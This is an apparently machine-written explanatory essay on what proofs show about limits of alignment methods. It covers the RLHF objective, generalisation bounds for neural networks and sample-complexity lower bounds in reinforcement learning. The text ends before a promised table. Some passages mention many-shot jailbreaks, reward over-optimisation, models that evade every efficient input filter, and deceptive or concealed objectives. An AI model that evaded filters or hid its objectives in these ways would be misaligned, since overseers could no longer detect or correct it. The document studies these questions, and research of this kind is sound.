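# What theory can prove about the limits of alignment methods for large learned models

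## What it means to prove a limit on an alignment method

An alignment method is a procedure meant to make an AI system behave as intended. The systems here are large neural networks, mainly language models, which learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers mostly judge alignment methods by experiment, applying them and testing the resulting models for failures. A smaller body of work uses proofs to establish what a method can never achieve, however carefully people apply it. Such a result, called a limit theorem, shows that a method, or every method of some class, must fail in a stated way under stated assumptions. Whether the theorem applies to a model in use depends on those assumptions, many of which concern how developers build and tune language models.

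### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a network on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. That continuation would be reasonable on a page of quiz questions, but it doesn't help a person who wants an answer.

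Post-training is all the later training that turns such a network into one that answers questions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Developers then tune the model on people's preferences, and often on tasks that a program, such as a unit test, can score. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes these stages as teaching form, taste and judgement.

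Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of tuning a model on preferences. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people give feedback on the model's outputs, typically by saying which of two they prefer. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, which gives any output a number meant to match those judgements. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn high numbers. The number is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what people want, and training only directly increases the number. The reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, was trained on 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert, and these had to represent everything users might ask.

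### The objective and its solution

Fix a prompt. Write p(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an output y, q(y) for the probability after tuning, and r(y) for the reward. RLHF looks for the q that maximises

average of r(y) under q − b · KL(q ‖ p)

The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The sum is over all outputs, and the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The number b sets how heavily divergence is penalized, so a smaller b lets the model move further from its starting point to increase reward.

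Without that price the problem has a degenerate answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward alone puts all probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the price, the best distribution is

t(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y)/b ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives this by setting the derivative of the objective to zero. There is also a quick check. Rewrite the objective in terms of t, and its value at any q comes out as b · ln Z − b · KL(q ‖ t). The first part does not depend on q, and the second vanishes only when q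 equals t, so t is the one maximum. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the model has only two possible outputs for the France prompt. It answers "Paris" with probability 0.2 and lists more questions with probability 0.8. The answer has reward 1 and the list has reward 0. With b = 0.5, the answer's factor is exp(2), about 7.39, and the list's factor is exp(0), which is 1. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 1.478 and 0.8, and dividing these by their sum gives the new probabilities, 0.649 and 0.351. This tilted distribution scores 0.41 on the objective, compared with 0.20 for the original model. A model that always answered would also score about 0.20, because a penalty of 0.5 × ln 5, or about 0.80, would be subtracted from its reward of 1.

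| b | Probability of answering | Probability of listing questions | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.595 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.351 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.932 | 0.068 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 1.61 |

The probability of the list of questions never quite reaches zero. An output that starts with zero probability also stays there, however high its reward, because multiplying zero by the factor still gives zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, shows as a corollary of a theorem that, as b shrinks towards zero, probability concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those the base model already supports. Theorists use "coverage" to mean the probability that the base model already gives to the desired outputs.

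The formula describes the best possible outcome of the optimisation, which real training may not reach. Fan notes that the algorithms in use optimise only approximations of this objective. Lambert reports that the starting point p is most often the model after supervised fine-tuning, rather than the raw base model. Developers can also repeat the procedure, using each tuned model as the next starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds have the same theoretical optimum as one round with b divided by k, so two rounds at 0.5 correspond to the table's row for 0.25. In experiments, this equivalence held for the learned reward, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated rounds than with a smaller b, a difference the formula does not explain.

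### The parts of a limit theorem

The formula implies a small limit theorem. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and some number R. Then for every starting model, every such reward and every output y, the tuned probability t(y) is at least p(y) · exp(−R/b), because the numerator of t(y) is at least p(y) and Z is at most exp(R/b). Someone could summarise this result as "RLHF cannot remove any behaviour", but readers would find that claim hard to assess without examining each part of the theorem.

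Any limit theorem has five parts: a class of models, a class of methods, a bounded resource, quantifiers and a conclusion. Here the model p may be any probability distribution, and the proof uses nothing about neural networks. The class of methods is narrow, containing only procedures that exactly maximize this one objective with a bounded reward. The bounded resource is the ratio R/b, which limits the reward's influence; in other theorems it is computing time, the number of human comparisons or the length of a prompt. The quantifiers are all "for every". The conclusion is a lower bound on a probability.

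Change one part and the result may go. Korbak and colleagues describe a different target for a chatbot that must never swear: multiply the probability of any text containing a curse by zero, leave all other texts alone and rescale. The forbidden outputs now have probability exactly zero. A program can achieve this by discarding each unacceptable sample and drawing again. The floor theorem is still true, and it has nothing to say about the filter. (Whether the filter can recognise everything it ought to discard is a separate matter.)

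The conclusion should also state how large the floor is, because "never zero" is true of both common and extremely rare behaviours. If a behaviour starts at one in a hundred and R/b is 2, the floor is about 0.0014, and a service producing a billion outputs a day would show the behaviour more than a million times daily. If the behaviour starts at one in a billion and R/b is 20, the floor is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. At that rate, the same service would take more than a million years to produce one instance.

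Summaries of a theorem tend to keep its conclusion and drop its conditions and definitions. For example, *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a theorem by Gaikwad as a proof that strong optimisation pressure, faithful capture of values and robust generalisation cannot all hold together. To apply that summary to a particular network, a reader also needs to know which models the theorem covers and how much pressure counts as strong.

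### Some network, most networks, this network

The relevance of a proved limit most often depends on whether it applies to some network, most trained networks, or one particular network. One constructed example is enough to prove that some network defeats a method. But that example may be a network that no training run would ever find, so it doesn't support the other two claims. A claim about most trained networks concerns what training tends to produce, while a claim about a particular network concerns one set of weights, which people can test directly.

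In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always sees actions of type A as worth 1. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise scores them at 0. Comparisons therefore favour A 60% of the time, although B's average score is higher, at 4. The example proves that learning from comparisons can pick the worse action, but it doesn't show how often real evaluators face such a pair. The failure also depends on asking only which option is better. Reliable numerical scores would have revealed the difference, though people are often poor at giving them.

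The order of the quantifiers matters too. If for every filter there is a model that gets past it, a developer may still be able to look at the model and then choose a suitable filter. That option is gone if a single model gets past every filter. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a result of this stronger form, in which Ball and colleagues construct language models for which no efficient input filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Because the models are constructed, the result proves only that such models exist.

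A worst-case result describes the hardest member of a class, and an average-case result describes the typical member under a stated distribution. For example, the simplest version of the quicksort algorithm, which splits a list around its first element, needs about 25 million comparisons on average to sort a million items in random order. Its worst input is a list already in order, which takes about 500 billion comparisons, and people often give sorted lists to sorting programs. A worst case can be rare under a convenient mathematical distribution and common in practice, or the reverse, and finding out which requires knowing what inputs people actually supply.

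Worst-case theorems about prompts apply more directly to practice than those about networks. Users who want forbidden output search for prompts that produce it, so a theorem about the worst prompt describes something people look for. People don't ordinarily search for the network on which a safety method does worst. The training procedure produces the network, and it has an inductive bias, meaning that it tends to settle on some functions over others that fit the data equally well. A theorem about the worst network in a class therefore needs a further argument that training ends up near that network, and this argument has to come from a theory of what training produces.

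### One method, a class of methods, or alignment itself

Claims about limits also differ in how many methods they rule out. A claim about one method leaves a developer free to use another. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of Mellum 2, a language model, never trained a reward model because a program could unambiguously check the response to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data. A theorem about errors in learned rewards does not apply to that stage of their training. The checks might have faults of their own, but showing that would take a different argument.

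A claim about a class of methods applies more widely. The floor theorem is such a claim because, as Fan observes, the objective is the same whether the reward comes from people or from a program. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that uses the formula for t to do without a separate reward model, to the extent that it reaches the same optimum. Hard filters are outside the class.

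A claim about the limits of alignment itself has to cover every procedure, including those not yet invented. The proof can then assume almost nothing about the method, so it usually relies on covering a very broad class of models or requiring success on every possible input. This makes the strongest claims the easiest to avoid in one respect, because the theorem no longer applies if a developer builds a restricted system or accepts a weaker guarantee. The developer may lose some usefulness or assurance by doing so, and the theorem does not measure how much.

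### The word "fundamental"

Writers on alignment use "fundamental" for all of these and for looser things besides. Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF and class ten as fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take "a method that is no longer a form of RLHF". This is a claim about one method, and they call the distinction "soft". They justify each classification in a sentence or two. For the tendency of optimal agents to seek power, the whole rationale is that power is useful to agents. They cite theorems by others at some points, but the classification itself is a matter of judgement. For example, they class the possibility of misleading evaluators as fundamental because human fallibility "cannot fully be overcome", yet they class evaluators' careless mistakes as tractable while granting that people will never stop making them. The appendix describes another of the ten,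 that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, as a limitation of "AI alignment itself". The survey may still be right about what goes wrong in practice, but its title is not evidence of a proof.

Over-optimisation happens when the proxy reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Lambert calls it "fundamental and unavoidable" with RLHF because the reward is a learned model, but lists ways to reduce it in the same passage. Gan and colleagues use "fundamental problem" to mean a basic open question, such as whether robust alignment is mathematically achievable at all.

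Großmann makes the strongest kind of claim, that alignment is not solvable, and supports it partly with theorems on the difficulty of verifying programs and networks. Großmann acknowledges that these are "general worst-case results", that they do not show every restricted system is hard to verify, and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. Großmann defends using them on the grounds that anyone who asks for a general guarantee is asking about rare and difficult cases too, so worst-case analysis is the right tool. That is correct against a promise to certify any system in any setting, but it does not follow that developers cannot make one particular network safe enough for its uses. On that question, Großmann relies on experiments in which safety training failed or was undone, and on the observation that even a tiny failure rate yields many failures over millions of uses. These may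 well be the better arguments, but they are not impossibility proofs, and researchers could answer them with new experiments or lower failure rates.

Someone can be far more pessimistic than this without claiming any impossibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as quoted by Großmann, wants all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", which presupposes that a solution exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, expects that people using present techniques will fail to align a system more capable than themselves, and that the first serious failure will leave nobody to try again. Yet he denies that the task is impossible in principle, and thinks that a textbook from a century ahead, with the simple ideas that turn out to work, might let people finish it in months. His forecast is about time, skill and the number of attempts,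 so refuting every limit theorem in the literature would not refute it, and proving a floor of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ would not support it.

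## What deep learning theory can and cannot predict

A theory of what training produces has to start with how well a network that fits its training examples will do on examples it has never seen. Success on new examples is called generalisation. The classical tool for studying it is the generalisation bound, a guarantee that the error rate on new examples exceeds the error rate on the training examples by at most a stated amount.

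### Counting models

Take one model, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and measure its error rate on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than g is at most exp(−2ng²). Training complicates this because it picks the model after seeing the examples, and may pick one that merely got lucky on them. The classical remedy is to require that no model in the whole class gets that lucky. If B bits are enough to specify any model in the class, there are at most 2^B models, and the chance that even one of them is off by more than g is at most 2^B · exp(−2ng²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for g gives

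g = √( (B · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most g for every model in the class, including the one produced by training.

A network with 100 million parameters, at 16 bits per parameter, takes 1.6 billion bits to write down. With 10 million training examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a gap of about 7.4. Error rates never exceed 1, so this guarantee rules nothing out, and theorists call it vacuous. If someone finds a description of the same trained network that takes only 1 million bits, the gap falls to about 0.19, so a network that errs on 5% of its training examples will err on at most about 24% of new ones. The formula also works when models have codes of different lengths, as long as B is the length of the chosen model's code and no code is the beginning of another. But people must choose the coding scheme before seeing the data, because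 otherwise they could give the shortest code to whichever network came out of training.

### The random-label experiment

Counting parameters would overstate a network's complexity if training reached only a small, simple part of the class of functions the network can represent. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small version of the image classifier Inception, with about 1.6 million parameters, learned every random training label. It scored 9.78% on test images, which is chance level for ten categories. With the true labels and the same settings, it again fitted the training set perfectly, but scored 85.75% on test images. Common aids to generalisation,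 such as cropping the images at random, raised that score to about 89%, so most of the accuracy did not depend on them.

A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of examples has the same value for true labels as for random ones. On random labels the actual gap between training and test error is about 0.9, so the bound must be at least that large, which makes it useless for true labels too. This argument rules out bounds based on several standard measures of complexity, including Rademacher complexity, which is defined by how well a class of models can fit random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks could effectively represent only simple functions, their training error on random labels would have been high. Networks do generalise on true labels, and *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that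 an informative bound has to use something more, such as compression, the geometry of the data or the bias of the training algorithm.

Theorists responded by narrowing the class to networks that training reaches, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Their proofs still relied on uniform convergence, the technique behind the formula above, which guarantees a small gap for all the models in a set at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) evaluated such bounds on five-layer networks that classified handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m grew, test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times the data, the error fell by almost two-thirds but the bounds grew nearly fivefold. These networks were trained on one example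 per step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no choice of set would help, including for a linear classifier and a wide neural network, both trained by gradient descent, whose test error is at most some small ε. Even if the set contains only classifiers that training outputs and that have test error this low, two-sided uniform convergence cannot guarantee a gap between training and test error smaller than 1 − ε. This can only happen if, for a typical dataset, some classifier in the set that was trained on other examples gets nearly all of that dataset wrong and almost everything else right. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute this to decision boundaries that are simple overall but have microscopic irregularities.

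Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem limits a method of proof rather than a method of training. The networks it describes generalise well, but uniform convergence cannot prove that they do. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with an explicit penalty on large weights. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in classification and regression, but may still be unable to explain why a particular algorithm succeeds on a particular distribution.

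### Guarantees for language models

Compression has been the more productive approach. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first bounds for language models that beat random guessing. They trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, but restricted it so that it had a very short description. Their upper bound on the error rate of the model's first guess at the next token was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The restricted model often wrote ungrammatical text. A model trained in the usual way wrote reasonable sentences, but its bound was vacuous.

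A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted individual tokens as examples instead of whole documents, which makes n far larger. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so they replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a related one that allows each token to depend on those before it. They could then use ordinary pretrained models, with each weight rounded to two bits. For LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, the bound on how often the model's first guess at the next token is wrong was 47.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter version it was 58.3%, because the model's longer description raised the bound more than its better fit lowered it. Versions tuned for dialogue had looser bounds, but the bounds concern next-token prediction, and dialogue tuning has other aims.

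*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by its training instead of its final weights. A student network generates candidate training samples, a teacher network selects among them, and the code records only the selections. Each selection takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the code stays short as long as the two nearly agree. At the same loss, larger models had shorter descriptions. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the generalization guarantees tightened as models grew, and if the trend continues, the bound on the gap between training and test loss will vanish. However, the code describes only the student, not the teacher that learned from real data.

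Developers could get a guarantee more simply by testing the finished model on fresh examples, but that would not help explain why the model generalises. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives the example of two add-ons to a network, one taking a thousand bits to describe and the other a million. If they make the same number of errors on the fresh examples, they get the same guarantee.

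All the bounds based on description length concern new examples from the same source as the training examples. The token-level bound is narrower. Lotfi and colleagues note that it covers only contexts that occurred in the data, with the next token drawn afresh. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the approach to post-training in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and state that their bounds fail under a change of domain unless labelled data from the new domain are available. Gan and colleagues doubt that the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed examples suits web text. The bounds also don't cover a user who searches for a prompt that defeats a safety measure, because that user isn't drawing prompts at random.

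Rare behaviour would be a problem even without distribution shift, because the bounds concern averages. Suppose a model misbehaves only on a type of prompt that makes up one in a million of the training distribution. This adds at most 0.000001 to its average error. For a model with a description of 1 million bits, the formula would require about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ examples to bring the gap down to that level. (A sharper formula applies to models with no training errors at all, and would require about 7 × 10¹¹.)

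### A mechanics of training

A generalisation bound does not explain how training produced the network it applies to. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) use results from several lines of research to argue that a theory of the training process is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that deal with motion.

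Some of these results come from networks simple enough that their training equations have exact solutions. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, without the nonlinear steps of an ordinary network. Its output is linear in the input, but its training is not linear in the weights. In the two-layer case, under suitable starting conditions, the relation between inputs and outputs splits into components that the network learns separately. If a component has strength s in the data and the network has learned strength a, then a grows at a rate proportional to a · (s − a). While a is small, it grows roughly exponentially at a rate proportional to s, so the network learns strong components first and weak ones much later. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, but these equations don't describe them exactly.

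Another simplification lets the number of neurons per layer go to infinity. The result depends on how the output scales as the network widens. One scaling produces a "lazy" regime, in which each weight barely moves during training, yet the many tiny changes together change the output a lot. Training then reduces to a well-understood form of regression, and theorists can predict test error accurately from the structure of the data. But the network's internal representations stay almost as they were at the start, whereas real networks learn new ones. A different scaling produces a "rich" regime, in which the weights move further and the representations change.

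The distinction matters at finite sizes too. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three target neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. With the same task and architecture, a single number set before training changed the kind of solution that training found, which is a clear case of inductive bias. Many theorists treat practical networks as approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

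Theory's most useful practical success has been with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers would like to find a good rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Analysis of the infinite-width limit shows how the learning rates and initial weights of different layers should change with width so that the network keeps learning new representations. In a 2022 experiment, Yang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, at several widths on a collection of Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the network widened under the standard set-up, but it stayed nearly constant under the set-up derived from theory, so a search on a small model gave the right value for a large one. The derivation strictly applies only in the infinite-width limit and does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at practical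 widths.

Theory also predicts roughly how curved the loss surface can get during training. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature c, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηc. Once c exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that used the whole training set at every step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, for several architectures and learning rates. Theorists can explain why the curvature stops rising there, but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

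Scaling laws for loss came from experiment before theory. Within a family of architectures, test loss falls as a power law in compute, dataset size and parameter count. If loss is proportional to compute^−0.05, for example, using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Developers can fit such a curve to small models and extrapolate to large ones. The curve gives the average loss over a large body of text, so a behaviour confined to a tiny share of that text could appear or disappear while barely changing the average.

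Separately trained networks resemble one another. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. If this convergence is general, a theory of one network may apply to others. How general it appears depends on how similarity is measured, and Simon and colleagues list the choice of measure as an open problem.

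### Average behaviour and particular goals

Their list of open problems has ten entries, several of them basic. No framework can reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws from the data and the architecture. Researchers have no general solvable model of a network that is nonlinear in both its inputs and its weights. Nobody knows why the optimisers commonly used for language models work better than simpler ones. Researchers widely believe that training favours simple functions, but they have made this idea precise only in special cases. Simplicity might mean a short program, a small circuit, small weights or something else, and a function can be simple in one sense but not in another.

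If honest behaviour and behaviour that merely looks honest to evaluators fit the training data equally well, theory does not currently support the claim that training a large language model will favour either one because it is simpler. Anyone who makes that claim needs to say which measure of simplicity applies and show that the favoured behaviour is simpler by that measure.

Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of average behaviour and coarse statistics rather than rigorous worst-case bounds. They expect their theory to fail in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this in order to get a simple picture elsewhere. That is a good tradeoff for choosing a learning rate, but a limit theorem about alignment usually has to cover one rare behaviour, or which goal a network will pursue in a situation unlike its training. Two networks could have the same loss,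 the same curvature and similar representations by some standard measure, yet differ in that behaviour or goal.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from 1996, shows that every learning method does equally well on inputs it has not seen, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs. For example, suppose each of the eight strings of three bits is labelled yes or no, and a learner sees six of the labels and must predict the other two. Four assignments agree with the six labels, one for each way of labelling the remaining strings. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both strings in one of these assignments, about one string in two of them, and about neither in the last. On average it gets one out of two, the same as guessing by coin flip. The same counting works for any number of strings and any learner, however it is trained.

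The average in the theorem gives equal weight to every assignment, and almost all assignments have no pattern. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, and 2^1,048,576 ways to assign each string one of two labels. There are fewer than 2^10,001 programs of up to 10,000 bits, so they can produce less than one in 2^1,038,575 of those assignments. The random-label experiment in effect picked an assignment at random, and the network scored at chance on new images. The true labels of photographs are very different from a typical random assignment. Simon and colleagues conclude from the theorem that deep learning must exploit structure common to the data on which it succeeds, such as the hierarchical organisation of both images and text.

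Wolpert's theorem establishes that any guarantee about unseen inputs must assume something about how they relate to the training inputs. It does not show that a particular alignment method fails on natural data. That conclusion would also require evidence that the intended behaviour is as patternless as a random table, or that it has a pattern the method tends to miss, and the theorem contains nothing about natural data that could support either claim. Nor can it identify a bad method, because all methods, including random guessing, perform equally well under the average it uses.

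### What alignment would need from theory

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out the results that are still missing. It gives inductive bias a central place, because that bias governs how a model acts on inputs unlike its training data. The agenda lists as open questions which choices of optimiser, architecture and data tilt the bias towards helpful behaviour, which tilt it towards deceptive behaviour, and how much the result depends on the random starting weights.

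Explanations of known failures mostly come after the fact. A model that has learned "A is B" may fail to infer that B is A, and a long prompt full of examples of compliance can lead a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. AISI describes current accounts of such failures as stories about brittle shortcuts and calls for a quantitative theory that could have predicted them. It proposes, among other things, finding the simplest artificial setting in which a failure on unfamiliar inputs is the most probable outcome of training. Such a result would describe what training tends to produce, which a constructed example does not.

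AISI knows of no earlier work on some questions. One is how quickly a model forgets its safety constraints as developers continue to fine-tune it, and whether anyone can prove an upper bound on the rate. Another is whether some measurable statistic would reveal an objective the model is concealing. A third is whether a compression argument could bound the probability that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past safety training, remains undiscovered. AISI also hopes theory will deliver impossibility results, so it does not assume that the answers will be encouraging.

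### Doubts about a general theory

Sceptics think that no general theory of deep learning will arrive, or that it will not matter if one does. They point out that capable people have worked on the problem for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that many of the phenomena to be explained appeared only recently, in large models, that experiments now give quick feedback, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. This is a fair answer to the claim that the project is hopeless, but it gives no reason to expect results soon. Another objection is that the networks theorists can solve are much simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues concede that building up to language models will take a long time, but point to partial theories that are already useful, such as the one for learning rates.

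Although others expect AI to work out the theory before people do, Simon and colleagues think people and AI systems are more likely to work it out together. They add that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can understand. Rapid progress in AI could prove their forecast wrong, but the argument about oversight would still hold.

The most important objection for alignment is that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to capture how a model behaves, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues accept that behaviour matters. They compare the study of networks to physics, biology and psychology, with their own theory as the physics and a model's personality and goals under psychology, the level furthest from it. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside trained networks. They hope it will connect the other two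 levels, but they describe it as still largely qualitative, and one of their ten open problems is to define mathematically the "features" that its practitioners look for.

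## What reinforcement learning theory can and cannot predict

In reinforcement learning, the training data depend on what the model does, whereas an image classifier sees the same photographs whatever it predicts. A language model is rewarded only for outputs it has produced, so training may never reveal that a better output exists. Theorists have proved that finding it can take an astronomical number of attempts. Deep networks often succeed anyway, and theorists have only recently found bounds that correlate with whether they succeed.

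### States, actions and samples

Theorists describe reinforcement learning problems as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states and a set of actions. Each action produces a reward and a new state, possibly at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in every state. An episode runs for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest average total reward.

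Text generation fits this description, as Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds one token to it. The reward often arrives only at the end, for example when a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem.

An algorithm that starts with no information about the rewards has to explore, which means trying actions with unfamiliar consequences. Its sample complexity is the number of episodes, or of single steps, that it needs before it returns a good policy with a stated probability. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys proven results about this number. When an algorithm can keep a separate record for every state, the best possible worst-case sample complexity is about S·A·H³/ε² episodes, ignoring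 constants and logarithms. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the horizon, and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best policy's total reward.

With 1,000 states, four actions, a horizon of 10 and a shortfall of 0.1, that comes to 400 million episodes. For language, the formula gives an impractically large number, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts, and each of them is a state. To learn anything in such a space, an algorithm has to apply what it learns in one state to similar states, which requires a useful way of describing states.

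### The hidden path

Suppose a pretrained network describes each state by d numbers, called features, and some weighted sum of these features closely approximates the reward still obtainable from each state. In supervised learning, a good linear representation keeps the number of examples manageable. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a reinforcement learning algorithm can still need exponentially many episodes.

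Their proof uses a tree in which every state offers two actions, left and right, each leading to a new state. After 30 choices there are 2³⁰ endpoints, a little over a billion. One endpoint has reward 1, and everything else in the tree has reward 0. A path that goes wrong at the last step gets the same zero as one that goes wrong at the first, so a failed attempt rules out one endpoint and gives no hint about which of the others has the reward. If the rewarded endpoint is chosen at random, a million attempts will find it with a probability of about one in a thousand. So for any algorithm, there is some placement of the reward on which it does at least this badly. Knowing where every action leads would not help, because that doesn't show which endpoint has the reward.

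So far the problem is a search for one rewarded endpoint among many, with no representation involved. Du and colleagues then added features that describe the tree well. A d-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, and they gave each state one of these directions as its features. At every level of the tree, exactly one state lies on the path to the reward. Using that state's features as the weights gives it a score close to 1 and every other state at that level a score close to 0, as an accurate prediction requires. But only someone who already knows the path can write down those weights. A learner that tries one endpoint also learns almost nothing about the others, because their features barely overlap.

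The theorem covers any algorithm that gets within 1/2 of the best total reward with probability 0.9. Up to a constant factor, such an algorithm needs at least as many episodes as the smallest of three numbers: the number of states, 2^H, and exp(dδ²/16). Here H is the horizon, d is the number of features, and δ is the largest error in the linear predictions. With a horizon of 40, 10,000 features and an error of 0.2, the smallest is about 70 billion, provided there are at least that many states. In a related construction, a linear rule picks the best action in every state with a clear margin, but the number of episodes needed still grows exponentially with the horizon or the number of features, whichever is smaller.

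Du and colleagues say that their result is not pathological, because the tree is hard for almost any choice of features. But that argument is only about features. The tree is hard because a near miss earns no reward, and the theorem does not show how many real tasks are like that.

The 2019 result left open whether perfect linear predictions would let the algorithm learn efficiently. Weisz and colleagues showed in 2020 that they would not, but in their example the best action was better than the alternatives by only an exponentially small amount. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) showed the same with an example in which one secret action is clearly the best in almost every state, and any other action leads to a dead end at least half the time. An algorithm can identify the secret action only by happening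 to try it or by reaching the last step, which becomes exponentially unlikely as the horizon grows.

The construction works only if the number of actions is exponential in the number of features. With 10,000 features, it has about 10¹⁵ actions. The difficulty also disappears if the algorithm can restart the environment from any state, or if the environment is close enough to deterministic. These conditions matter in practice because people often train in simulators they can restart, and text generation is deterministic once the model has output a token.

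Impossibility results carry over from linear functions to neural networks more easily than guarantees do. Du and colleagues note that networks can represent all linear functions, so the worst case for networks is at least as bad. Guarantees don't transfer this way, and Steier warns that applying linear guarantees to features from an arbitrary deep network can create misleading confidence. Guarantees for deep networks do exist, but their conditions are demanding. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) bounds the reward lost by one type of deep algorithm in terms of six separate errors, provided that the training data sufficiently cover the states that matter. For the version that reuses stored experience, as practical systems do, a proof that all six errors shrink is still needed.

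### Comparing bounds with practice

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested how well such bounds describe real tasks. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic decision problems from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated games), and 33 grid worlds. The horizons range from 10 to 200 steps, and each problem has between 3 and 18 actions. They used a program to list every state and transition in each problem, with up to tens of millions of states, so that they could calculate each bound exactly.

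They then ran two standard deep learning algorithms for five million steps on each problem. PPO, which developers also use to tune language models, found an optimal policy in 95 problems. DQN, which learns to predict the total reward from each action, did so in 117. The table compares these results with five bounds. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a bound put the solved problems in exactly the right order of difficulty.

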